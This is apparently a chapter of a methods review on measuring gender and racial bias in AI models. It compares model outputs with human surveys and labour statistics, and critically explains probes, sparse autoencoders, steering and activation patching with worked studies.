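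### Comparison with people and official statistics

A count of men and women means little without something to compare it with. One option is to ask people the same questions as the model. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) did this in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* to test the common advice that a model describing a stranger should mention physical features and avoid "he" or "she". They collected 316 descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", and 304 Americans rated how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a nonbinary person had each feature. People linked 53% of the descriptions significantly more to one gender than to the others, so following the advice often only makes the gender less explicit.

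Sixteen models answered the same questions. Their correlation with the average human rating ranged from 0.17 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models also used the middle of the seven-point scale more than people did, so they understated the strongest associations.

Some models declined to answer, mostly when the question was about nonbinary people. Sometimes they declined by giving the lowest rating while objecting to the question. Assessors need to count these refusals separately, because averaging them with the other ratings would make an objection look like a belief that nonbinary people rarely have, say, brown eyes.

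The human ratings also depended on the choice of descriptions. For features that people had listed after looking at pictures, a stronger link to women usually went with a weaker link to men (a correlation of −0.61). For features from novels, the two ratings tended to rise together (0.27). A test with only the picture-based features would have made gender look much more like a single scale from male to female. Raters agreed least about nonbinary people, which limits how closely any model could match their ratings of this group.

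For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), Kazemi, Popli and colleagues asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States whether men or women in their country more often did each of 12 jobs and 10 household tasks. The researchers asked eight models the same questions. Then, without mentioning gender, they asked the models to write scripts and other media about a person in each role.

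When asked directly, the five general-purpose models agreed well with the local respondents, with an average correlation of 0.81. But their scripts included more men than their direct answers implied, an average of 66% across the 22 roles, compared with about 44%. For cooks, the share of men was 16% in the direct answers and 79% in the scripts. These percentages are rough because the researchers had to convert answers such as "most often men" into numbers (they chose 75%). When they put both kinds of output on the same three-point scale, about three quarters of the difference still remained.

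The shift towards men also depended on the language of the request. For India, Kenya and Nigeria, it was small and not statistically significant in English. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no effect in Hausa. Testing only in English would have missed most of the shift. One model, UlizaLlama3, shifted slightly towards women instead. Its developers had trained it further on conversations mainly with pregnant women and new mothers, which may well be why.

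Kazemi and colleagues also checked their survey against labour statistics. The American answers, though from only 30 people, correlated with the official figures at 0.95. The Indian answers correlated at only 0.42, but at 0.89 for formal jobs such as doctor and engineer. Official surveys tend to undercount women in informal work, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the statistics, and an assessor can't assume that official figures are always more accurate than a survey.

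### Copying, exaggerating and distorting a pattern

An assessor who has something to compare the output with can ask what the model has done to the pattern. The model copies the pattern if its output has about the same proportions, exaggerates it if the output leans further in the same direction, and distorts it if, for example, a minority group becomes the majority.

The cooking images that Rudolph and colleagues cite are an example of exaggeration. They come from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who calculated for each activity

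b = images with a woman doing it / images with a woman or a man doing it,

first in the training images and then in the model's labels for new images. The difference between the two is the amount of exaggeration. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training images and in 84% of the model's labels, so the model added 17 percentage points. (The better-known figures of 33% and 68% are the gaps between women's and men's shares.) Across 212 activities the average exaggeration was 5 points, and it was about 7 points for activities in which one gender had made up more than 70% of the training images.

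A model can exaggerate an imbalance between groups just by maximizing its accuracy. If two thirds of cooks are women, "woman" is the better guess for any cook whose picture is too blurred to show their gender. A model that always guessed this way would label all the blurred cooks as women, although only two thirds of them are.

This may also explain part of a newer result. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that image generators drew men 93.0% of the time for male-dominated jobs, a higher proportion than in the labour statistics. But they also drew men 68.3% of the time for jobs without a strong stereotype, which looks more like a general bias towards men, because guessing from the job alone should give a nearly even split.

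In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) found a clear case of distortion when they asked four models to guess whether people pictured at work were male or female. The pictures hid the face and any other obvious sign of gender. About 92% of American hairdressers are women, but the models answered "male" for 88 to 97% of the hairdressers. They also answered "male" for most babysitters and cleaners. No job held mainly by men had a majority of "female" guesses. The pictures came from an image generator and one person checked them for visible gender, so subtle male cues might have survived. Even so, a model that had copied or exaggerated the workforce's gender split would have answered "female" for most of the hairdressers.

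Whether a model copies or distorts depends on what its output is compared with. Compared with the survey answers, the scripts in Kazemi and colleagues' study distort who does the cooking. Compared with film and television, where about 75% of characters are male, a male share of 66% looks more like a slightly weakened copy. The models may have learned how scripts usually go from such media and who actually cooks from other text. A report that a model "amplifies bias" is hard to use unless it states the reference for the comparison.

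### What direct questions miss

The models in that study would have passed a test made up only of direct questions. Kazemi and colleagues cite work by Kristian Lum and others, who found that standard bias tests in English did not correlate with tests based on realistic tasks such as writing stories.

Multiple-choice tests have a particular weakness, which the German study illustrates. Gnadt and colleagues adapted a well-known benchmark in which a short text mentions a man and a woman and a question asks, for example, whose job is suffering because of family obligations. The text doesn't reveal the answer, so "unknown" is correct. The score is

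(1 − u) × (2p − 1),

where u is the share of correct "unknown" answers and p is the share of the remaining answers that follow the stereotype. GPT-4o mini was correct 93% of the time. With that accuracy, its score could not have exceeded 0.07 even if every other answer had been stereotyped. A low score here is fair, since the model seldom stereotyped anyone in the test. But a story has no "unknown" option, and all eight models in the study reproduced stereotypes in their free writing as well.

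But free writing sometimes reveals less than a forced choice. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked the four models to describe what the person in the picture was doing, three almost never mentioned gender. The preference for "male" appeared only when they had to choose. This preference may be harmless in a captioning tool that can write "a person", but not in software that has to fill in a field for gender.

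A chatbot's guesses about its own user are even easier to miss. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 constructed conversations to test what Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B inferred about a simulated user. The user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing by friends. Some users mentioned only neutral things, such as bread, while others mentioned things that people stereotypically link to an age, gender, race or social class, such as miso soup or beer. The models' inferences were tested after up to six rounds of conversation.

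When users had not stated their group and asked a question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But stereotypes did appear in responses to indirect requests. For example, after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked Llama for a story about themselves at a festival from "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

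Probes of the models' internal states showed larger effects. For Gemma, the probe predicted that the user was Asian in 98.8% of the conversations with Asian stereotypes, compared with 7.4% of the neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers trained the probes on introductions such as "I am a 16-year-old" and then applied them to conversations about other things. For some attributes, Gemma's probe became increasingly erratic even in neutral conversations. The festival story is better evidence that the model's guess can affect a user, although it is only one example.

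Stating their group at the start gave users some protection against stereotyped inferences, but not always enough. When a user gave one gender and then mentioned interests stereotypical of another, Llama's probe indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often. The researchers found no suitable stereotypes about nonbinary people, so the tests include nonbinary users only when their stated gender conflicts with a stereotype about men or women.

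Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the guesses by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal states, in this case one taken from the probe. Steering towards the group that the user had stated worked well. By the end, the model gave that group the highest probability in more than 77% of conversations. If they steered too strongly, the answer broke down into repetitions of the group's name. For users who had not stated a group, they steered towards "no information". This generally failed, and the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before.

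## Reading categories from a model's internal states

An assessor who can run a model on their own computers can also record its internal states and look for social categories in them. This requires the model's parameters, which only some developers publish. The usual tool is a simple classifier called a probe. It is fairly easy to build a probe that scores high but much harder to interpret the score.

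### How to build a probe

The first step is to collect inputs whose category the assessor already knows. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* used 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, written by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, because Chen and colleagues had no real conversations labelled with the users' attributes. The instructions for a male user, for example, required the conversation to reflect his gender. When GPT-4 then classified the users' gender from the conversations, its answer matched the assigned gender 93% of the time.

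The second step is to run the inputs through the model and record its internal states. Chen and colleagues added the words "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and recorded each layer's state at the last word. In the model they studied, Llama 2 Chat 13B, each state is a list of 5,120 numbers.

Next, the assessor trains a classifier for each layer. For gender, it might estimate the probability that the user is male as

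p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))).

Here h is the internal state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for most male users and close to 0 for most female users. The weights also form a direction, and moving the internal state along it raises p. If there are more than two groups, the assessor can train one classifier per group and choose the group with the highest probability.

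The last step is to test the classifier on inputs it was not trained on. Chen and colleagues held back a fifth of the conversations. At the best layer, the probes were right about age in 98% of them, gender in 94%, education in 96% and socioeconomic status in 97%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the same conversations determined which layer was best.

Assessors deliberately keep probes simple, because a more powerful probe might itself infer the category from scattered information that the model had never combined.

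### Why a high score may only reflect the wording

A model computes its internal states from the input, so they can contain traces of anything the input mentions. If a user writes about "my grandchildren", a probe can use traces of that phrase to predict that the user is older, even if the model does nothing with the user's age. Probes can reach high accuracy even on untrained networks with random parameters.

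Chen and colleagues argued that their probes were not simply picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. But accuracy would also rise for a probe that relied only on traces of the word "grandchildren". Chen and colleagues recorded the state at the last word, which was the same in every conversation about a given attribute. Before the first layer, this state contains nothing about the user, and the layers then gradually add information from earlier words, including any such traces.

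In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that a classifier can reach from simple features of the input, such as word counts, without using the model. The ceiling is the best score that any classifier could reach from the full input. For a numerical target T, such as a person's exact age, and simple features O, the floor is

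1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

the share of the variation in T that O can explain. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead.

The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the probe recovers this share of it:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tried this on a well-known claim that Llama 2 represents where places are. The probe for places around the world scored 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. A baseline that used only short letter sequences from the names scored 0.61. The probe therefore closed 77% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, or (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61). For places in New York City, the probe scored 0.36 and the baseline 0.33, so the probe closed only about 4% of the gap. Place names there often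 contain a borough name or a number, and the probe may have been using only those.

A probe can't show that a model has inferred users' gender if there is no headroom between the accuracy of a word count and the best accuracy any reader could achieve. This happens when every user states their gender, because a word count is then enough to find it. It also happens when nothing in the conversations depends on gender, because even a perfect reader could only guess.

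### The user-attribute probes against their floor

Garg trained classifiers for the four user attributes on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences. The table compares these classifiers with the probes. The calculation assumes a ceiling of 1 because the actual ceiling is unknown.

| Attribute | Probe accuracy | Floor (95% interval) | Share of headroom, from these rounded scores | Share that Garg reports |
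|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) | 0 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.94) | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) | −0.33 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.98) | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The last two columns differ because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, so rounding a score to two decimals can change the share considerably. Garg therefore recommends comparing the raw scores when the headroom is this small. All four probe scores lie within the floor's margin of error. Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes on the state at the end of the user's own message, and all scored below the floor.

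Garg concludes that these accuracies cannot establish whether the model has an internal model of its user. The imaginary users were written to reveal their attributes, so both a word count and a real user model would score well. Distinguishing the two would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

One approach is to test on text from a different source. When Garg trained the word-count classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender. Garg attributes part of the original accuracy to GPT-3.5's writing style. This explanation is doubtful for gender, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama's conversations reached only 0.77. Llama's users may have revealed their gender less clearly. These lower baselines leave more room for a probe to do better, but Garg's comparison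 includes no probe scores for this harder test.

An assessor can also train one classifier on the word counts and another on the word counts plus the internal states. If the second does better, the states add information that the first could not get from the word counts. This test is more informative than comparing the accuracy of a probe with that of a word-count classifier, because the two could be equally accurate but right about different users.

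### Probes on real people

Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 volunteers, who asked the chatbot for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. Nobody had told the volunteers to reveal anything about themselves. After six rounds of conversation, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Guessing "adult", "college" and "female" for everyone would have done better, because all 19 had a university degree, 17 were under 35, and 11 were women. Those guesses would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming that neither of the two oldest volunteers was over 64.

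The probes' mistakes are better evidence for a user model. One man noticed that the probe had classified him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses, although he had not mentioned his gender. The researchers saw several cases where the probe was wrong and the chatbot's answers matched its mistake. Unlike accuracy alone, these cases connect the probe to the model's behaviour, though a few anecdotes can't prove that the chatbot has a user model.

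Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained and tested probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B using about 34,500 real conversations from some 2,700 people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. They never put the same person's conversations in both the training and the test data, so that a probe could not score well by recognising that person's writing habits.

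The probes mostly beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. They were scored by macro F1, which penalises both missing members of a group and wrongly including others, and weights every group equally. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included, and around 70 with two equal-sized groups, where guessing would score about 50. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

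Even these modest scores may partly reflect what people chose to talk about. In one of the two collections, women more often discussed cooking and travel, and men more often discussed AI, sport and music. A word count would also pick up these differences, so random guessing is too weak a baseline. The results also make it unlikely that accuracies above 90% on invented users would carry over to real ones.

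### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find the category that it was trained on. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a category in advance. It converts an internal state h into a much longer list of features,

z = φ(W h + b),

where W is a large table of weights, b is a list of constants, and φ sets most of the results to zero. A second part of the network then tries to reconstruct h from z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, in the hope that each feature will come to stand for one recognisable thing. This is only a hope, since nothing in the training requires a feature to match a human concept.

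The features have no names, so researchers have to interpret them. Usually they have a language model read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and write a short description. To check the description, they can have a model use it to predict which other passages will activate the feature. An assessor interested in race still has to find the relevant features among thousands, often by training a probe on the features.

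Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, combined the two methods to measure, for example, whether a model links "doctor" more closely to one gender. They trained a probe for each concept, moved the internal states along its direction, and recorded which autoencoder features changed. Their bias score is

| cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female) |,

where each word stands for the list of changes that its concept produced. Because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't reveal which gender is closer. Its agreement with tests of the model's output also varied enormously. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation ranged from −0.94 to 1.00 depending on the test, so the score is not yet a substitute for examining outputs.

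### Race in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for race in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They used hospital discharge summaries for adults who had described themselves as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. For each summary, they recorded the highest value of each of about 16,000 features, then trained a probe to predict race from these values.

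In both models, the most predictive feature responded to the term "African-American". For a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one white patient, the feature was stronger in the Black patient's note 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, compared with 50% by chance. The feature also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. A feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b responded to a similar mix. A probe for race would not have revealed these associations, because its score doesn't show which words it relies on.

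Ahsan and Wallace then artificially strengthened the feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger, and none of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. Strengthening a feature for white patients had little effect, but the comparison is imperfect because the two features came from different layers.

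Ahsan and Wallace had to use different layers because they could not find a feature for white as a race in the middle layers. The candidate features there responded to the word "white" in general, including in "white blood cell". An assessor who searched only those layers might have concluded that the model has a category for Black patients but none for white ones, when the autoencoder had failed to separate the race from the colour.

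Existing descriptions of the features were also often wrong for medical text. A feature labelled as being about vehicle repairs responded to heart valve replacements, and one labelled as about highways responded to "bypass" in the surgical sense. Ahsan and Wallace had another model write new descriptions based on the hospital notes. They used the new descriptions to collect seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

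These features explained little of how race affected more realistic tasks. The researchers gave the models pairs of medical cases that differed in the patient's race, and asked about a diagnosis or pain treatment. Race shifted the models' preference between "yes" and "no" in all five comparisons, but setting the race features to zero changed that preference by less than 3%. In the simpler task of inventing a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, switching off the single strongest feature had reduced the share of Black patients from 88% to 46%. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the models' representation of race may be more spread out in complicated tasks, and mixed with medical concepts.

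### Race and ethnicity across many units

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found more direct evidence that racial information is spread out. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences from hospital notes and machine-written toxic statements about ethnic groups. Some of the hospital sentences stated the patient's race, while others contained only indirect cues, such as a need for a Russian interpreter.

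After training probes for each group, the researchers checked which words each probe's direction would make the model more likely to produce. With direct mentions, these were mostly words such as "African" and "Asian". With indirect cues, the direction for white patients made "Russian" and "Moscow" more likely in all three models, because Russian was the most common language among the white patients whose notes mentioned a language. The probe labelled "white" was therefore detecting something closer to "Russian-speaking", and would probably work badly at a hospital with few Russian patients.

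A probe can also score reasonably well without an interpretable direction. On the toxic statements, Qwen's probe identified the correct group out of four 75% of the time, but the 20 words most strongly associated with its direction for Black people were mainly code fragments and unrelated words.

Hu and colleagues then looked for individual units, the small components whose combined output changes the internal state at each layer. They ranked units in the last four layers by how closely their output matched a probe's direction, and kept those that raised the probability of words clearly fitting the group. No single unit represented a race as a whole. Some raised the probability of the group's name, and others did so for countries, Chinese surnames, terms about colonies (for Native Americans) or, in one case, "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation" (for Black people).

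The word lists are neat partly because the researchers discarded units that didn't fit. A more independent test was whether the units were most active in text about their own group. Units for Latinos passed this test in Llama and Qwen, but those for Asians and Native Americans often failed it. A unit's activity also didn't reliably predict its influence. Llama wrongly classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian from indirect cues. The units linked to indirect cues about Asians were active throughout, but reversing the output of the units linked to direct mentions corrected more of the errors.

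The clinical part of the study covers only three racial groups, because the notes included too few patients from others. The method may also miss units that carry racial information only in combination. The study supports the claim that these models encode race in many places, but it doesn't provide a complete list of those places.

### What a report of a reading test must state

A sound report names the target category, the input that the model received and the simple features used to set the floor. Garg recommends fixing these before looking at any probe scores, since someone could otherwise choose a weak floor to make the probe look good. If several floors are reasonable, the report should give each of them. For a hiring model, the first might use only the applicant's name, the second add schools and hobbies, and the third use every word in the application.

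The report must then give the probe score, the floor and the ceiling, with margins of error, and make clear whether the ceiling is an estimate or an assumption. It must also break accuracy down by group. In the hospital notes that stated race, Mistral's probe had an accuracy of 91% but a macro F1 of only 0.70, which suggests that it did much worse on the smaller groups.

Readers also need to know where the inputs came from, whether anyone told their writers to reveal the category, and how the assessor separated training from test data. The report should list any groups the assessor left out. Chen and colleagues dropped nonbinary users because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) probes three newer models for 13 user attributes and excludes three to six of its 44 classes, depending on the model,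 because they had too few training examples. Even a high average score does not show how well the probes work for people in those classes.

An assessor who uses a sparse autoencoder should report which layers it covers, how many features it has, how they searched those features, and whether anyone checked the feature descriptions on the kind of text being assessed. If the search finds nothing, the assessor should claim only that they found no feature for the category in this autoencoder at those layers. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no racial features in a model, yet its mortgage decisions changed when they steered it along a direction derived from Black and white applicants' names.

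## Testing whether internal categories affect decisions

A probe may predict a mortgage applicant's race from a model's internal states even if the model's decision depends only on income and debts. To find out whether a category affects decisions, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the decision changes.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of claim that studies of internal states often confuse. Observing the states can show that they predict race. Intervening on them can show that a certain change alters decisions in the cases tested. It takes more evidence to show what the model would have decided about a particular applicant if the internal state had been different. An intervention that alters decisions also doesn't prove that the model normally uses that state to make them.

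### Adding a direction and swapping states

Steering often starts from a mean difference. Researchers run a model on N pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, record the internal state at one layer for each, and compute

μ = (1/N) Σ (h_B,i − h_W,i).

Here h_B,i is the state for the version of pair i with a typically Black name, and h_W,i is the state for the version with a typically white name. Income and debts are the same in both versions, so their direct contribution cancels out. The researchers then run the model again and replace the state h at that layer with

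h′ = h + d · α · μ,

where d is +1 for a push towards the Black-name average and −1 for a push towards the white-name average. The strength α is the number of times they add the average difference. The later layers continue from h′ as usual, and the researchers count how many decisions change.

They can also delete a direction. If v is the direction scaled to length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − α (v · h) v,

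where v · h measures how far the state extends along v. A strength of 1 deletes that component exactly. A strength of 5 overshoots and leaves a component four times as large pointing the opposite way.

Patching swaps states between inputs instead. The researchers save the state at one layer and word position while the model processes one text, then write it over the corresponding state while the model processes another. If the second output becomes more like the first, the swapped state contained something that affects the output. Trinley and colleagues used this method to study pronouns. Researchers can also swap only part of a state:

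h′ = (h_target − P h_target) + P h_source,

where P keeps only the part of a state that lies along the directions thought to encode race. Everything else about the target applicant stays the same.

Patching inserts values that the model itself produced for some input, whereas steering can add a difference of any size. This distinction greatly affects how the results can be interpreted.

### Mortgage decisions

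Tripathy and Buckmann, of the Bank of England, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to approve or deny 1,500 matched pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name, from lists of 15 each. The model approved 27.27% of the white-name applications and 27.13% of the Black-name ones. It decided differently in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the white name. The 95% interval for the gap is about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, though reusing the same names makes the true uncertainty somewhat larger. The model's confidence, measured as the difference between its scores for "approve" and "deny", didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

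Yet the internal states did differ. The length of μ grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and then suppresses it. But μ was about 1% of the size of a typical state both at layer 24, where the growth began, and at layer 46, where it peaked, so much of the growth may reflect the states getting larger. The drop at the end may also reflect a change in scale, since models of this kind usually rescale the state just before producing an answer.

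For the steering tests, the researchers randomly selected 100 of the pairs. The model had approved 32 of the white-name applicants, and the researchers steered its activations for these applicants towards the Black-name average at strengths of up to 40. The strongest steering in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Steering had little effect in early and late layers.

To test whether the late differences still mattered, Tripathy and Buckmann took μ from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. A strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They take this as evidence that the late layers still carry a racial signal that could change decisions but normally doesn't. However, μ from layer 46 is much longer than μ from layer 24, so adding ten times the layer 46 vector may simply be a larger change than adding forty times the layer 24 vector. They do not report a comparison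 at equal size.

Steering in the other direction had much less effect. Few denied Black-name applicants were approved when steered towards the white-name average. The paper calls this asymmetry a directional bias that no test of outputs would find. But the comparison changes both the direction of steering and whether an approval or a denial has to be reversed. Denied white-name applicants also mostly stayed denied when steered towards the Black-name average, so it may be easier to steer this model into a denial than into an approval. The best comparison would be with approved Black-name applicants steered towards the white-name average. The paper's design includes this test, but its text seems to mislabel the result as being for denied applicants.

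Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B also had equal approval rates and growing internal differences, but the asymmetry was reversed. Steering worked best on Black-name applicants, and in later layers. An assessor therefore can't assume that a direction that produces denials in one model will do so in another.

Steering did not reliably change decisions in a third model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers' software blocked every answer except "approve" and "deny", so the model would have produced a decision even if steering had made it incoherent. At the layers where steering had any effect, the model gave less than half of its probability to those two answers. Reports of such tests should state how much probability the permitted answers received.

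Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders to look for race features in four layers of Gemma, accounting for credit score, income and the other details, but found none. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it. Steering doesn't require finding such a feature, because μ includes every number in the state.

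The researchers also ran a placebo test, using pairs of two white names or two Black names. The resulting mean differences were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals, so it is unlikely that just any change of name would have had the same effect. The test doesn't show that the racial direction has a stronger effect for its length than the others, because multiplying a shorter difference by the same strength produces a smaller change. The researchers could have settled this by scaling all the differences to the same length, but they do not report doing so.

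### Perceived expertise and hiring

Fuentes and Mueller steered with their direction from beginners' to experts' statements instead of a racial one. A person's expertise score is

E = h · e / ‖e‖,

where e is the expertise direction and ‖e‖ its length. They gave three models 111 résumés for an IT job, each in four versions whose names suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. The models had to answer whether to hire the candidate.

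| Model | Hired with expertise added | Hired without steering | Hired with expertise subtracted | Range across the four groups, without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% | 46.8 to 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% | 76.6 to 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% | 94.6 to 95.5% |

Steering changed the hiring rate in every model, but in Gemma 2 9B it did so only when the researchers subtracted the direction. The differences between the four groups were small and not statistically significant. With 111 résumés per group, the margin of error for each Gemma 2 2B rate was about nine percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gap.

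Steering a model along a direction can strongly affect its decisions even when that direction doesn't explain the decisions it makes without steering. Subtracting the expertise direction cut Llama's hiring rate by more than half, which on its own would suggest that the model hires people it represents as experts. Without steering, however, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted (0.17 against 0.16).

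The label "expertise" may also be too narrow, because the direction may partly represent a good candidate in general. Fuentes and Mueller built directions for other qualities, such as collaboration and adaptability, and most were similar to the expertise direction. Adding the collaboration or adaptability direction made Llama hire everyone, and subtracting them lowered its hiring rate to 85.4% and 88.5%.

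They also built a hiring direction from résumés that were relevant or irrelevant to a job. Subtracting it reduced Llama's hiring rate to 2.7%. This large effect is unsurprising, because they had chosen the layer and word position at which the direction most favoured "yes" over "no" on 20 of the IT résumés.

The paper's main text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether race and gender affect the expertise score, and the same problem arises for hiring. According to the main text, the internal signals differ between groups, but according to an appendix, the scores for either direction show no significant group differences. The evidence for income is better, because telling the models that a user had a high or low income also changed the reading level of the models' answers. Until someone resolves the conflict, an assessor should cite this study for the effect of steering on hiring,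 not as proof of hidden racial or gender bias.

### Patients' gender and race

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used patching to find out where a model represents a patient's gender and race. When OLMo 7B wrote short descriptions of patients with a given disease, it made 98% of sarcoidosis patients and 94% of multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 64% and 76% of actual patients in the United States.

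The researchers saved the model's activity for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and wrote it over the activity for the name of the disease. They took this activity from the part of each layer that processes every word separately. To measure the effect, they calculated a rewrite score,

(p* − p) / (1 − p),

where p is the probability of "Male" before patching and p* the probability afterwards. If patching raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, for example, the score is 0.5, because it has closed half of the distance to certainty.

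The score was highest at layer 18, a middle layer, but an ordinary patch there didn't change the gender of the patients described. When the researchers doubled the inserted values, all the patients became male. The text remained fluent, and in the example they print, the medical history hardly changed.

The swaps also transferred gender when the source text never stated it. Activity for "prostate", taken from a request about prostate cancer, had the same effect once it was scaled up. It also worked outside medicine, in sentences about nurses and secretaries, where it replaced the female pronoun in 25 of 26 cases at five times its normal strength. One swap worked without scaling. Activity from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96%. This is better evidence about normal use than the scaled results, because the model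 itself had produced the inserted values.

The model's representation of race was spread across more layers than its representation of gender. The model described 74% of hepatitis B patients as Asian and 69% of sarcoidosis patients as Black. Patching affected race both at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20, but changing one layer had less effect than it did for gender, even with scaling. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better. Hu and colleagues later found a similar spread in other models, so a failed patch at a single layer is weak evidence that race has no influence.

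Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether the patched categories affected a medical judgement. They took 1,000 summaries of hospital stays by women with anxiety, replaced gendered words with neutral ones, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with a patch for "Female" than with one for "Male", and 8.25 points more often with a patch for "Black" than with one for "White". The gaps varied considerably between four wordings of the question.

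The researchers also checked the patch against ordinary input by stating the patient's group in the question. This produced gaps of 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 for race. The close match for gender suggests that the patch, although they had doubled it, had roughly the same effect as stating the gender. For race, the patch may have exaggerated the effect, but the gap varied too much between wordings to be sure. All of these results come from one fairly old model.

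### Personalised recommendations in five models

Differences in a model's internal states between two conversations may also predict how much its answers differ. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested this in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, using five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations on the same topics. In each pair, one conversation hinted at the user's race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, and the other had neutral remarks instead. Both ended with a request for five movies.

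They measured the internal difference as

s = ‖h_cued − h_neutral‖ / ‖h_request‖,

where h_request is the state when the model receives only the request for movies. Across the 50 pairs for each kind of hint, a larger s usually went with a larger difference in recommendations if that kind of hint changed the recommendations at all. The correlation reached 0.87 for hints that the user was Asian in Llama 3 8B. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models. Hints that the user was white changed none of them, and there the correlations were weak.

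A correlation like this doesn't establish a cause. Conversations with stronger hints differ more as texts, which could increase both the internal difference and the difference in movies. Yan and colleagues therefore also used patching. They copied the state from a conversation with hints into its neutral partner, one layer at a time, and measured how far this moved the probabilities for the first word of the answer:

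effect = 1 − D(patched, cued) / D(neutral, cued).

D is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The actual formula adds a small constant to the denominator and limits the result to between 0 and 1. An effect of 1 means the patched model's probabilities match those for the conversation with hints. The researchers used this score to choose the layers for their other tests.

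They then deleted the average direction for a category while three of the models were answering. The largest effects came at a strength of 5, which goes well past deletion. At a strength of 1, a comparison of plot summaries showed that the recommendations shifted significantly as expected in 11 of 18 tests. The share of movies associated with the category fell significantly in only 3 of the 18.

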